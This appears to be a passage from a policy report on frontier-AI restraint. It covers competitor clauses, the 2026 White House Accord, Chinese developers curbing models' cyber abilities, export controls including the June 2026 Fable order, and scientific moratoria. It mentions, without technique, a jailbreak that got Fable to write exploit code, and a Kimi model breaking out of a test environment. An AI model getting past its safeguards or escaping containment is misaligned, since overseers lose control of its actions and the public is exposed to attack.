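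Anthropic has kept some discretion, as its policy says it would "strongly consider" pausing in other circumstances. If it decides to proceed largely because competitors' systems already pose similar risks, it must analyse those competitors in a published report. Its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps govern the company, must then approve the report.

The withdrawn pledge affects the two capabilities differently. The policy defines a "highly capable" model as one that crosses a threshold for automating AI research, so the promises to delay don't depend on a model's abilities in biology or hacking. For known biological and chemical weapons, Anthropic separately plans to maintain or improve its current protections, including classifiers and access controls, whatever its competitors do. For novel weapons, Anthropic recommends that the industry make models very hard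 to steal, even for a well-resourced group, but it promises only to apply protections as strong as its current ones to a wider set of uses. The policy has no threshold for cyber-offence, so the limits on Mythos Preview apparently rest on separate decisions that Anthropic can reverse without breaking this policy.

OpenAI's clause depends on a more visible event, a rival releasing a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI then "may adjust our requirements". Fortune (2025) reported that critics singled out this line when the framework appeared. Under the clause's conditions, OpenAI would first confirm that the risks had really changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and judge that it didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also still keep its safeguards at a more protective level.

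A release is easy to notice, so OpenAI could respond quickly. But OpenAI would judge for itself whether it had met most of these conditions, and the clause doesn't cover a rival that keeps a dangerous model for its own use. The clause is also a weak threat to the rival, for the same reason that weakening a biology filter is poor retaliation. OpenAI announced the rewrite in August 2026, but *Path to Astra*, which it published on 1 September, still linked to the April 2025 version.

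### A shared promise without a shared limit

If developers can't safely hold back alone, they could promise to hold back together. The White House Accord is the broadest such promise among American companies so far. The heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed it on 29 September 2026, along with OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* reports that Microsoft's Satya Nadella and Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, attended the meeting but didn't sign. President Trump called the one-page document "morally binding", but no court can enforce it.

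The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* quotes much of the accord. The companies agree to monitor their models' capabilities in "areas like cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical threats", and to ensure that the models don't hack into systems "in unintended ways". A company could meet both terms while selling a model that hacks very well on request. The signatories set no level of capability at which any of them would hold a model back.

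The accord could still help if it let each company learn sooner what the others were doing, but as written it probably won't do much of that. The outside auditor reports to a committee of the audited company's board. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the accord establishes no common auditor or testing method, so two companies could both pass their audits under quite different standards. The signatories agreed to meet regularly to work out standards, and the text acknowledges that lawmakers might later turn the steps into law.

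Embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a company with an employee's access, would shorten the delay more directly. In September, Anthropic committed to hosting them, and OpenAI followed. But thezvi observes in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that the companies haven't provided full employee-like access, partly because they want to protect their intellectual property. Vaynman and Volpe found the same conflict between access and secrecy in arms inspections.

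### Restraint that no rival matched first

Companies sometimes hold back without waiting for others. On 30 November 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed training of its next-generation model by at least six weeks to improve the model's alignment and make its weights harder to steal. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Amodei called the decision proactive and denied that any incident had triggered it. Anthropic is also moving more than 100 employees from building models to safety and security work, in addition to dozens it had already moved.

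The delay is real but limited. Smaller-scale research continues and will make up some of the lost time, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026). The delay also applies to a whole model, not specifically to its hacking or biology capabilities. Anthropic's shares rose about 7% when the market opened, which suggests that investors didn't expect the delay to cost much. But one morning's price is weak evidence, and weekend rumours that Anthropic had made a breakthrough in defeating encryption may also have raised it.

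In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) gives a reason why restraint might benefit a company even if rivals don't reciprocate, which he calls the "Race to the Top". Anthropic asks recruits who chose it for some responsible practice to explain why to the companies they turned down. Those companies, he writes, then become much more interested in the practice, and customers and the media can have a similar effect. In the game, this raises R for a company known for its restraint, which narrows the gain from cheating.

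The mechanism seems plausible for practices that job candidates can see and care about, but less so for a quiet change to a biology filter. thezvi suspects that some candidates praise a practice mainly because they want to fit in at Anthropic. He also objects that Anthropic, by staying at the frontier, pushes its rivals to race on capability as well as safety.

Amodei doesn't think setting an example is enough. He wants a law that would make companies wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more powerful model to help develop the next one. Anthropic will try a 14-day wait on its own. Competition probably accounts for much of the difference, though a trial might be short for other reasons too.

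### Why did Chinese developers cut hacking ability?

In autumn 2026 several Chinese companies acted in a way that was closer to a special norm. Ding and Anderson, reporting for Bloomberg in November, describe recent models from Alibaba, Tencent and Moonshot AI as having weaker offensive cyber abilities and better defensive ones. Tencent reduced its Hy4 model's cyber functions before release, and Alibaba withheld the weights of its latest flagship Qwen model. These companies compete with American developers and one another, and they had signed no agreement to hold back.

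Moonshot has published the most detail. According to The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*, the company removed cyber-related data from the text and practice environments it used to train Kimi K3.1 Pro, while keeping general coding skills. On a test of finding and exploiting software flaws, the model scored 81.0%, compared with 90.5% for a similar version without these measures. It failed twice as often as that version but still beat its predecessor, so Moonshot slowed the growth of its models' hacking ability without reversing it.

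Moonshot designed and ran the test, and nobody independent has verified the result. Ding and Anderson give no measurements for Tencent or Alibaba, so the size of those reductions is unknown. A developer that wanted credit for restraint without giving up much could choose a test that makes a small change look large, or remove the material its own test covers and leave similar skills intact. An outside laboratory could check fairly easily by testing the released models on tasks the developers had never seen.

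Anticipated regulation explains the timing best. China's commerce ministry published draft export controls on 16 October that would ban exports of some offensive AI tools, and Moonshot announced its reductions about a week later. A week is too short to filter the training data and retrain a model of roughly three trillion parameters, so the draft can't have prompted the work. Moonshot may have known the controls were coming, or it may have started for other reasons and found this a convenient time for the announcement. Tencent released Hy4 in early November, so a late response to the draft is more plausible in its case.

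Commercial interest could also explain some of the evidence. Alibaba can charge for access to a model that customers can't download, so withholding the weights could be profitable whether or not it improves security. Developers that want foreign customers also have a reputation to protect. In October the security firm CrowdStrike reported that hackers had used a DeepSeek model to attack organisations in 14 countries. Moonshot's earlier Kimi K3 had broken out of a test environment at the UK's AISI. Reducing models' ability to exploit software may also have lost developers little revenue, since few paying customers choose a general model for that ability.

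There are also signs of a shared norm. Yao Shunyu, Tencent's chief AI scientist and a former OpenAI researcher, said that models' cyber ability, "and soon the bio ability", would reach a threshold where they could do harm. American developers often justify their restrictions in similar terms. Moonshot stated that it aimed not to release open weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". This relative limit works much like a competitor clause, because whenever another company advances the frontier, Moonshot can release a more capable model and stay within the limit.

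But nobody has reported the Chinese companies criticising or shunning a developer for releasing an unreduced model, as they would under a norm in the full sense. For now, expected regulation probably explains the reductions better than a norm does, with commercial interest making it easy to comply. If the companies keep the full hacking ability in versions for the Chinese market, or if the ministry drops its plan and they restore it, the export rules were probably the main reason for the reductions. If they extend the reductions to biology before any regulator asks, a shared norm becomes a much more likely explanation.

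## Can export controls hold a line around a capability?

A developer can drop its own limits when a rival does, but violating an export control can bring fines or prison. The prospect of such controls may already have led some Chinese companies to weaken their models' hacking ability. But governments designed export law for goods and documents that cross borders, whereas an AI company can serve a foreign customer while its model stays on a server at home.

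### A list, a licence and a definition of export

An export control starts with a list of items, described precisely enough for sellers to tell whether their products are on it. Licence requirements state which destinations, customers or uses need government permission. The law also has to define what counts as an export. In the United States, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) runs this system for dual-use products under the Export Administration Regulations.

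An American company that wants to sell a listed chip to a customer in Shanghai looks up the chip's classification number, checks whether chips with that number need a licence for China, and finds out who will use the chip and for what. BIS can grant the licence, refuse it or attach conditions. Emailing the chip's controlled design to Shanghai is also an export. Giving the design to a Chinese engineer in California who isn't a US permanent resident is a "deemed export", because US law treats releasing controlled technology to a foreign person inside the country as an export to that person's own country.

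BIS can also act without a list entry. It can send one company an "is informed" letter requiring a licence for a particular item or customer. The requirement applies at once, with no public consultation. The law firm HSF Kramer (2026) notes that BIS sent Nvidia such letters about products for China.

### Encryption and the length of a key

In the early 1990s, US rules treated encryption products as munitions. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *US Limits on Anthropic Fable AI Could Hurt Cybersecurity*, reports that Peter Swire, who advised Presidents Clinton and Obama, sees the dispute over those rules as a precedent for the one over AI. Companies could sell strong encryption at home but had to weaken it for most customers abroad. The usual limit for mass-market software was a 40-bit key, which has about a trillion possible values. Netscape therefore published two versions of its web browser, one with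 128-bit encryption for Americans and one with 40-bit encryption for everyone else.

Key length was a good measure by the standards of AI policy. Anyone could check it, and it closely tracked the government's main worry, whether intelligence agencies could still read foreign messages. The limit eroded anyway. In 1995 Damien Doligez, a researcher in France, broke a 40-bit Netscape session in eight days using his institution's ordinary computers. Foreign companies could sell stronger products, and online shops needed them. Phil Zimmermann's encryption program PGP spread abroad over the internet soon after he released it in 1991. Prosecutors investigated him for three years and then dropped the case.

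The definition of export also caused trouble. The State Department let a textbook containing encryption code leave the country but required a licence for a floppy disk of the same code. The mathematician Daniel Bernstein sued for the right to publish his own encryption program. In 1999 an appeals panel agreed that source code could be protected speech, but the court later withdrew that opinion to rehear the case. By January 2000 the Clinton administration had lifted most limits on retail products.

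In *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*, Hoefer (2026) concludes from the history of encryption export controls that governments can control intangible code. That seems legally right, but the controls worked poorly in practice. In 2015 researchers discovered that many websites still accepted the weak export-grade keys, and that an attacker could trick modern browsers into using them. By then the control no longer served its purpose and was endangering Americans too.

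### Intrusion software and what it is built to do

The about 40 states in the Wassenaar Arrangement agree on common export control lists and write them into their own laws. In December 2013, after reports that European firms had sold spyware to repressive governments, they added an entry on "intrusion software". They defined this roughly as software designed to evade a device's monitoring or defeat its protections, and then to take or change data or make a program run an outsider's instructions. The entry controlled systems for creating, delivering and operating such software, and technology for developing it.

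This definition describes a capability quite directly, and it covered much of what security researchers do. A researcher who explained to a foreign software maker how to exploit a flaw was passing on technology for developing intrusion software. When BIS proposed an American version of the rule in May 2015, it received more than 250 comments, most of them critical. International companies feared their staff would need licences to discuss a flaw with colleagues abroad. HP withdrew its sponsorship of a Tokyo hacking contest that year because of the legal complexity.

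BIS shelved its proposal, and American negotiators went back to Wassenaar. In December 2017 the members exempted technology exchanged to disclose vulnerabilities or respond to incidents. BIS issued its own rule only in October 2021, with a broad exception for ordinary security work.

Under the amendment, whether an exchange needs a licence depends on its purpose. A researcher can send exploit details to the software's maker without a licence but may need one to send the same details to a spyware firm. This works reasonably well when the sender knows the recipient, but an AI company that answers millions of prompts a day usually doesn't know why somebody wants the answer.

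### The rule on model weights

In January 2025 the Biden administration put AI models on the export control list for the first time. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) covered advanced chips and the weights of certain advanced closed models. FedScoop's *Biden administration unveils export controls on AI models, chips* reports that the Commerce Department justified the controls by citing dangers including chemical and biological weapons and offensive cyber operations.

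The BIS export rule used the amount of computing in a model's training, not its ability in biology or hacking, to decide which weights needed a licence. According to Mondaq's *BIS Issues Long-Awaited Export Controls On AI* (2025), the rule applied to models trained with at least 10^26 computing operations, a level that BIS believed no existing model had reached. It exempted published weights and any closed model trained with fewer operations than the most compute-intensive published model. If somebody had published a model trained with 3 × 10^26 operations, a closed model trained with 2 × 10^26 would have been exempt, even if it were much better at writing exploits.

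*The LLM Mirage* (Gupta and Reddie, 2026) argues that such thresholds fail in two ways. First, they can miss dangerous systems that are small, such as Ukrainian military models that run on modest hardware and are about a thousand times smaller than the smallest language models. Second, they are easy to bargain away because nobody has defined the harm they are supposed to prevent. When the Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule, it cited the burden on industry and the damage to diplomacy but did not address the weapons risks. BIS stopped enforcing the rule but left it formally in place for another 18 months.

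Gupta and Reddie would define weaponised systems by their effects instead of by computing power. A system would count as weaponised if someone intentionally used it to cause harm or if it had the "objective immediate capability" to do so, and evaluators would test for this with regularly updated benchmarks. This definition tracks the danger much more closely than computing power does. But it would cover any model that can produce working exploits for unknown flaws, which now includes the leading general models. Regulators would still have to decide which users of those models to stop.

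### Eighteen days in June

Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public on 9 June 2026. Mythos 5, the same model with fewer safeguards, went only to a few Glasswing partners. A week earlier, President Trump had signed an executive order inviting developers to let the government examine certain models for up to 30 days before release. HSF Kramer points out that the order expressly creates no mandatory licensing.

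Researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, found a way around Fable's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the vulnerability. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, passed the finding to officials, according to Reddie's *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (2026).

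Commerce's letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) describes an order to suspend access for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including those Anthropic employs. HSF Kramer reports that the company had 90 minutes to comply. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so it switched off both models for everyone. Swire thinks the government's "real goal was to block use by everyone, Americans included".

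On 26 June the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, partly eased the order. In a letter quoted by Reddie, he found that "appropriate safeguards are in place to permit certain trusted partners" to use Mythos 5, and he lifted the licence requirement for a list of organisations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees. The model with fewer safeguards was therefore restored first, to government-approved users, while the public version remained unavailable. By then the order worked much more like trusted access than an export control, since a foreign engineer at a listed company could use Mythos 5 and an American at an unlisted one could not.

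Commerce withdrew the controls on both models on 30 June, and Anthropic restored access the next day. Gold's *White House lifts export control on Anthropic* quotes Lutnick as saying that officials had worked with the company "to analyze and approve Fable 5". The word "approve" is striking because the government had disclaimed any licensing of models four weeks earlier.

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) sets out what the company changed and promised. It trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases, at the cost of flagging more harmless coding and debugging requests. It also made four commitments:

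- to give the government earlier access to models that materially advance capabilities relevant to national security, and to their safeguards, with Anthropic staff to help test them
- to tell officials quickly about significant jailbreaks (ways around a model's safeguards) and patterns of misuse
- to provide staff and computing power for joint security research
- to work towards a shared, voluntary standard for the industry

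Anthropic says these partly continue existing work, and doesn't call them conditions of the withdrawal. None of them sets a level of hacking ability at which Anthropic must hold a model back.

### Was the danger new?

*A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) summarises the government's account, as given by David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI adviser. According to Sacks, a credible partner had shown that people could get past Fable's guardrails, and Anthropic refused when officials asked it to fix the problem or withdraw the model. He said the bypass enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon" and presented the order as a reluctant last resort.

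Hoefer relays a different explanation, from a single source, that officials feared a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos and might copy it. Anthropic says the government never raised this. The two concerns need different remedies, because a better filter on Fable would not stop an intruder from using Mythos.

Anthropic replied that the bypass was narrow and that the vulnerabilities were minor and already known. In its later tests, three other models, including GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tried, even the less capable Claude Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the one exploit demonstration. Anthropic ran these tests itself, but outsiders can easily repeat them because customers can use all of those models. The company warned that recalling every model with a narrow jailbreak would "essentially halt all new model deployments", but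 it agreed that the government should be able to block unsafe releases under a transparent process set out in statute.

Hoefer describes the underlying disagreement as one between two tests for controlling a model. Under an incremental-risk test, which is a test of uplift, a government controls a model only if it adds materially to what an adversary can already do. Under a capability-based test, a sensitive ability is enough to justify control, whatever else is available. The incremental test spares companies and allies from controls that deny attackers very little. The argument for the capability test is that nobody can take an ability back once it has spread, so waiting for proof may mean acting too late. The capability test is also easier to administer, so Hoefer thinks agencies will be drawn to it.

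If Anthropic's comparisons are right, it clearly had the better argument about this bypass on the incremental test, because Haiku could write the same code and switching off Fable kept nothing from an attacker. The government's best reply is that one hole in the filter suggests there may be others, and a larger one would expose abilities that Haiku lacks. Anthropic had already conceded that someone would probably find a universal jailbreak, one that unlocks a wide range of harmful behaviour, but thousands of hours of testing before release had not produced one. The dispute was therefore about how much risk to accept from a filter that everyone knew was imperfect, and the government had published no standard for deciding that.

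Dozens of security specialists urged the government in an open letter to lift the order. Alex Stamos, discussing the letter with Tech Policy Press, said that other available models could also do a lot of damage. Stokel-Walker gives two examples of what defenders stood to lose. Mozilla had used Mythos Preview to find 271 vulnerabilities, which it then fixed in one version of Firefox, and Cloudflare had used Mythos to test whether several minor flaws in its systems could combine into a serious one. These examples somewhat overstate what defenders lost, since Anthropic said its other models remained available.

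The timing still mattered. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is Losing the AI Credibility War—to Itself* cites estimates that China's leading models were three to eight months behind America's. That lag roughly sets the length of the defender's window. Eighteen days is about a fifth of the shorter estimate and less than a tenth of the longer one. The damage to trust may last longer. Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, reportedly told other G7 leaders that the ban showed the danger of relying on American models.

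### Does answering a prompt release technology?

Bloomberg published the letter on 16 June. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* identifies two powers that the letter cited. The first is a regulation on military-intelligence uses and users in certain countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela, but the letter applied to foreign nationals of every country and named no military-intelligence use. The second is a provision of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security.

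Even if the models are controlled technology, Commerce had to show that letting someone use them is an export. For a user inside the United States, that depends on the deemed-export rule, which applies only when a company "releases" technology or source code. BIS explained in 2016 that briefly seeing an item isn't necessarily a release, and that potential access isn't one either, because it doesn't reveal the underlying technology. A Fable user sends a prompt and gets an answer, but never sees the weights, the architecture or the code.

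The government would most likely argue that answering a prompt can be a release because of distillation, in which a rival asks a model enormous numbers of questions and trains its own model on the answers. Anthropic has accused Chinese laboratories of doing this. In response, Harvard Law Review compares distillation to reverse-engineering ordinary software. A skilled engineer can often reconstruct a program's source code from the version that computers run, yet the regulations exclude that version from the definition of a deemed export. If selling a program isn't a release even though a buyer could laboriously reconstruct its source code, it is hard to see why distillation should make answering a prompt a release.

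Of the three things Rozenshtein says Commerce might have been trying to control, model weights fit export control law best, because they are the technology itself. But the weights never leave Anthropic's servers, so controlling them would mainly affect the company's foreign staff, some of whom might be needed to fix the safeguards. General access to a running model fits worst, because export controls have not traditionally covered foreign customers' use of American online software.

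The third possibility is the model's output. The regulations define technology to include information necessary to develop or use other controlled items, and an answer explaining how to build a controlled hacking tool might qualify. Just Security makes a similar point about a foreign user who gets a model to write missile-guidance code. This theory comes closest to controlling a capability, because it applies to the dangerous answer however the company built the model. But as Harvard Law Review notes, the letter named two models and no outputs. The company would also have to judge every answer before sending it, and the classifiers it already uses for this produce many false alarms.

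Sanctions law covers services more clearly than export law does, but Congress has barred the president from using it to restrict "informational materials", which may include a model's answers. Overall, Commerce's reading of "release" looks weak. The House also seems to have doubted that existing law plainly covered foreigners' remote use of controlled technology, since in January 2026 it passed the Remote Access Security Act to extend export controls to such use.

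### One lawsuit and a rule about chips

No court appears to have ruled on the question. Anthropic never challenged the order in court, but one of its customers, Legion LegalTech, sued the government on 23 June. Legion is an American company with staff in Canada, and it had built its product on Fable. The Next Web (2026) reports that it asked a federal judge in Washington to cancel the order. According to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026), Legion argued that the order exceeded the Export Control Reform Act. Commerce withdrew the order a week after Legion sued, which may have left the judge with nothing to decide.

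No general American rule on access to models has followed either. The executive order's review remains voluntary, and RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* reports that a classified threshold determines which models the review covers. Officials have also relied on requests, as in June, when they asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6 to a small group of approved partners. OpenAI agreed but objected to this becoming the long-term default.

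The general rule that BIS issued on 19 November 2026 covers chips. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) explains that the new rule formally ended the 2025 rule on weights and extended licensing to data centres abroad that rent computing power to companies with headquarters in China, Macau and certain other countries. The threshold is 12 million units of what BIS calls total processing performance, equal to about 760 Nvidia H100 chips. At 40% of their rated speed, those chips would need more than ten years to perform the 10^26 operations that the 2025 rule used to define an advanced model.

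Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) adds that the rule covers remote computing used to train or supply models for companies from those countries. The rule can therefore affect who gets a model, but it applies regardless of what the model can do. The one exemption based on use is for systems that only recommend products or content, such as those on shopping sites.

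WilmerHale notes that BIS had long advised that its rules didn't cover renting out computing power, because that was a service, and that BIS had backed the Remote Access Security Act, which still isn't law. A court could therefore question parts of the new rule on much the same grounds as the June letter.

### China's draft

On 16 October 2026 China's ministries of commerce and of science and technology proposed adding 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI, to the country's export-control catalogue. The draft either prohibits exporting each technology or requires a licence. Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026) summarises the entries, which are of quite different kinds.

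Two of them describe hacking abilities. The draft would prohibit the export of AI technology that generates malicious code, adapts it to evade defences and automatically produces new variants, if it meets specified thresholds and could attack critical infrastructure, defence or core government systems. AI technology for discovering vulnerabilities would need an export licence if it meets specified benchmarks. Like developers' stage rules, the draft treats building an attack more strictly than finding the flaw. A ministry spokesperson told Global Times, a state newspaper, that malicious-code tools could threaten "the shared security of humanity" if non-state actors acquired them.

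Other entries cover large models regardless of their capabilities. A company would need a licence to export a model's weights, source code or architecture if the model meets any one of three tests. ChinaTalk (2026) reported that no released Chinese model was thought to have reached the first threshold, 10^26 training operations, but that four models, including Kimi K3 and Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 Max, had reached the second, two trillion parameters. Developers choose how many parameters a model has, so they could stay just below the second threshold.

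The third test is whether a model ranks in the world's top ten on public evaluations. The draft doesn't specify a ranking body, and the measures include overall performance, volume of use, training efficiency and safety. ChinaTalk reads this to mean that a high rank on any one measure could be enough, so a model might need a licence for ranking highly on safety alone. ChinaTalk thinks the large-model entries mainly protect intellectual property and groups the cyber entries with those mainly about state security. If that is right, only the cyber entries resemble a special norm.

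China's draft would control the transfer of a restricted model, whereas Commerce used its letter to try to control access to one. Foreigners could use a restricted model through an app, a website or a programming interface without the company needing a licence, but installing the model on servers abroad would count as an export. The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026) reports that a provider using its own overseas servers could qualify for automatic approval. China's version is much easier to apply, but a foreign attacker could still use a large Chinese model's hacking capabilities through its website. Akin describes the exclusion for hosted services only in relation to restricted models, so it may not extend to the prohibited malicious-code tools.

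None of the AI entries cover technology that is already public through open-source release or academic publication. The ministry also proposes automatic licences for restricted technology that companies release as open source. This gives developers a reason to publish large models before the rules become final. The automatic licences would not cover the prohibited entries, so a developer would apparently break the rules by releasing a model that is too capable of producing malicious code. Once the weights were public, however, anyone could pass them on.

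The draft would prohibit the export of certain technologies for modifying pathogens and for gain-of-function work, which gives an organism new or enhanced properties. National Law Review's *China’s Proposed Biopharma and AI Technology Export Controls* (2026) says the exceptions for other biomedical products don't apply to these technologies. They are laboratory methods, and none of the AI entries that Akin lists covers the design of biological agents.

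The ministries don't appear to have issued a final version of the draft catalogue. Comments closed on 15 November, and two days later *技术出口目录修订（上篇）* (2026), a guide by the Chinese law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal, still described the 40 entries as proposals. But one part has applied since 16 October, requiring exporters to register transfers of any listed technology in advance. The ministry therefore learns what companies are exporting before it settles the rules.

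### Capability or proxy?

Most of these controls exist because of concern about a capability, but only a few base the licence requirement on that capability.

| Control | The worry behind it | What brings an item or user under it |
|---|---|---|
| US encryption rules, 1990s | Foreign messages that intelligence agencies can't read | Key length |
| Wassenaar entry, 2013 | Spyware in the hands of repressive governments | What the tool is designed to do; since 2017, also the purpose of the exchange |
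| US rule on weights, 2025 | Weapons development and cyber operations | Training computation |
| US letter, June 2026 | A way around Fable's safeguards | Two model names and the user's nationality |
| US chip rule, November 2026 | China's use of advanced computing | Amount of computing power and the customer's headquarters |
| China's draft, cyber entries | Attacks on critical systems | Measured ability to write malicious code or find flaws |
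| China's draft, large-model entries | Loss of intellectual property, and security | Training computation, parameters or ranking |

Wassenaar and the Chinese cyber entries show that a government can write an export control for a specific capability. Such entries work best for specialised tools like spyware kits, which have few other uses. A general model that hacks well because it codes well is harder to classify. Jincheng Tongda & Neal suggest that classification under the Chinese draft may depend partly on whether a system is mainly for sensitive uses. If so, general models will often fall outside the control. If measured ability alone is enough, the entry could eventually cover every leading coding model, and China would face the objections that security researchers raised in 2015.

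Proxies avoid that problem but introduce other errors. A limit based on model size and computing power would cover a large translation model and miss a small one built for hacking. Nationality is a worse proxy because it has so little to do with intent. If Anthropic had been able to check users' nationalities, the June order would have let an American criminal keep using Fable while cutting off a hospital's security team in Toronto.

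Naming a model may be the most workable proxy, though it looks crude, provided that the choice is based on measurements of what the model can do. Commerce's Center for AI Standards and Innovation already tests frontier models before release and could do the measuring. According to Hoefer, the government lacks a published standard connecting test results to restrictions. Without one, companies can't tell which finding will trigger the next letter, and rival developers can't settle on a common limit if the threshold is classified. War on the Rocks similarly argues that even a sound technical case needs a trusted, standard process for evaluating it.

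Regulators would still have to name each new model in a control built this way, and the control could delay a capability's spread only while companies kept the weights private. Export controls would probably work better in biology, because they can also cover the pathogens, equipment and laboratory methods that a weapon requires. For cyber-offence, an attacker abroad may need only the model's answer, and American law still doesn't clearly treat that answer as an export.

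## Can professional standards hold where law is absent?

Export controls leave gaps, and hardly any law covers AI protein design. Scientists have sometimes restricted dangerous work themselves before a legislature did. In July 1974 a group of American molecular biologists asked colleagues around the world to put off some of the most exciting experiments in their field, and as far as anyone knows, their colleagues complied.

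### What a profession can refuse

A profession can punish a member only by withholding something the member needs. Doctors need a licence to treat patients, so a licensing board can end a career by revoking it. Doctors also train alongside one another for years and learn what their colleagues won't tolerate, so boards seldom have to threaten anyone.

A research biologist doesn't need a licence, but does need an employer with a laboratory, a funder, journals and colleagues who will write references. Any of them can respond to a breach of professional standards by refusing their support. The refusal hurts only if someone discovers the breach and the biologist can't get the same support elsewhere.

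### The pause of 1974

Fredrickson (1991), in *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA*, traces the pause to a phone call in 1971. Paul Berg's laboratory at Stanford planned to combine DNA from a monkey virus with DNA from a virus that infects bacteria, and to put the result into a bacterium that lives in the human gut. The monkey virus caused tumours in hamsters. Robert Pollack, a microbiologist in New York, rang Berg to object, and Berg postponed that part of the work after consulting colleagues.

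By 1973 researchers had a simple way to join DNA from different organisms, and in July 1974 a committee led by Berg asked scientists everywhere to defer two kinds of experiment. One would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins. The other would join DNA from animal viruses, including cancer-causing ones, to other viruses or to DNA that copies itself in bacteria.

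The National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* describes the pause as "universally observed". Cook-Deegan's *Do Research Moratoria Work?* makes the more careful claim that no violations are known. The difference matters because the Soviet Union was expanding its secret weapons programme in the same years, and no Western journal or funder could see what its scientists were doing.

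The pause was easier to keep because it covered only a few experiments, lasted about seven months, and involved scientists who worked in the open and mostly knew one another. A biologist who cheated could gain little without publishing, which would have revealed the breach. An AI company, by contrast, can profit from a capability without telling anyone how it got it.

About 150 people met at Asilomar in California in February 1975 to decide what should follow the pause. They agreed to resume work under safeguards that grew stricter with the estimated hazard. Only four or five people opposed the final statement, including James Watson, who had helped to call the pause. Within a day, a committee of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, adopted the statement as interim rules for federally supported laboratories. The profession had therefore relied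 on voluntary compliance alone for only the seven months of the pause.

### What breaking the rules cost

Early in 1977 Axel Ullrich, a researcher at the University of California, San Francisco, cloned the rat insulin gene using a ring of DNA that the NIH committee had approved but the NIH director had not yet certified. He apparently misunderstood the difference at first but, according to Cook-Deegan, learned of the problem at a laboratory meeting about a month before he confirmed his result. He later destroyed the bacteria and repeated the work with certified material that was technically less safe.

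His laboratory's directors announced the achievement in May without mentioning the breach. It became public only when a reporter for *Science* wrote about it in September. The university and NIH investigated and took "no further action". Years later, in a patent case, a federal judge relied on facts that neither investigation had revealed.

Martin Cline, a physician at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), faced much heavier penalties. In 1980 he put recombinant DNA into two patients with a severe blood disease, one in Israel and one in Italy, while a UCLA committee was still considering a similar proposal. The Israeli committee had approved a plan without recombinant DNA, and Cline didn't tell it about the change beforehand. NIH withheld $162,283 from one of his grants and put conditions on the others, a penalty that the US health department's appeals board upheld (DAB, 1982).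 Cook-Deegan adds that Cline resigned as head of his department and for three years had to attach the investigators' report to certain grant applications.

NIH could punish Cline because its rules covered all such research at any institution it funded, including experiments paid for with other money. Cook-Deegan thinks the damage to Cline's reputation hurt him more than the lost grants. Both penalties depended on his wanting to remain an academic scientist.

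### When the experts disagree

In 2011 two teams, led by Ron Fouchier in the Netherlands and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, altered the H5N1 bird flu virus so that it spread through the air between ferrets, the usual stand-in for people. The natural virus had killed more than half of the few people known to have caught it. Both teams had finished their experiments by the time other scientists objected, so the objectors could only try to stop publication.

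*Biosafety, biosecurity, and bioethics* describes how the editors of *Science* and *Nature* asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), which advises the US government, whether to publish. The board recommended leaving out the details needed to repeat the work. But Epstein (2025) notes in *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens* that the board had no legal power over the journals.

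The board changed its mind in March 2012, after Kawaoka and Fouchier had revised their papers. NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012) reports a unanimous vote for publishing Kawaoka's paper in full and a 12-to-6 vote for publishing Fouchier's data and methods after further revision. The majority thought that the mutations didn't produce a virus that was both highly lethal and airborne, and that the findings could help health officials watch for dangerous strains. The minority thought Fouchier's paper would directly help someone misuse the work. Both sides wanted a way to share sensitive results only with people who had a legitimate need for them, much as trusted access is now meant to do for AI models.

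Meanwhile, 39 influenza researchers, including the papers' main authors, had paused this type of experiment for 60 days, and they later extended the pause to about a year. The pause was easier for them to accept because the papers that caused the dispute were already written.

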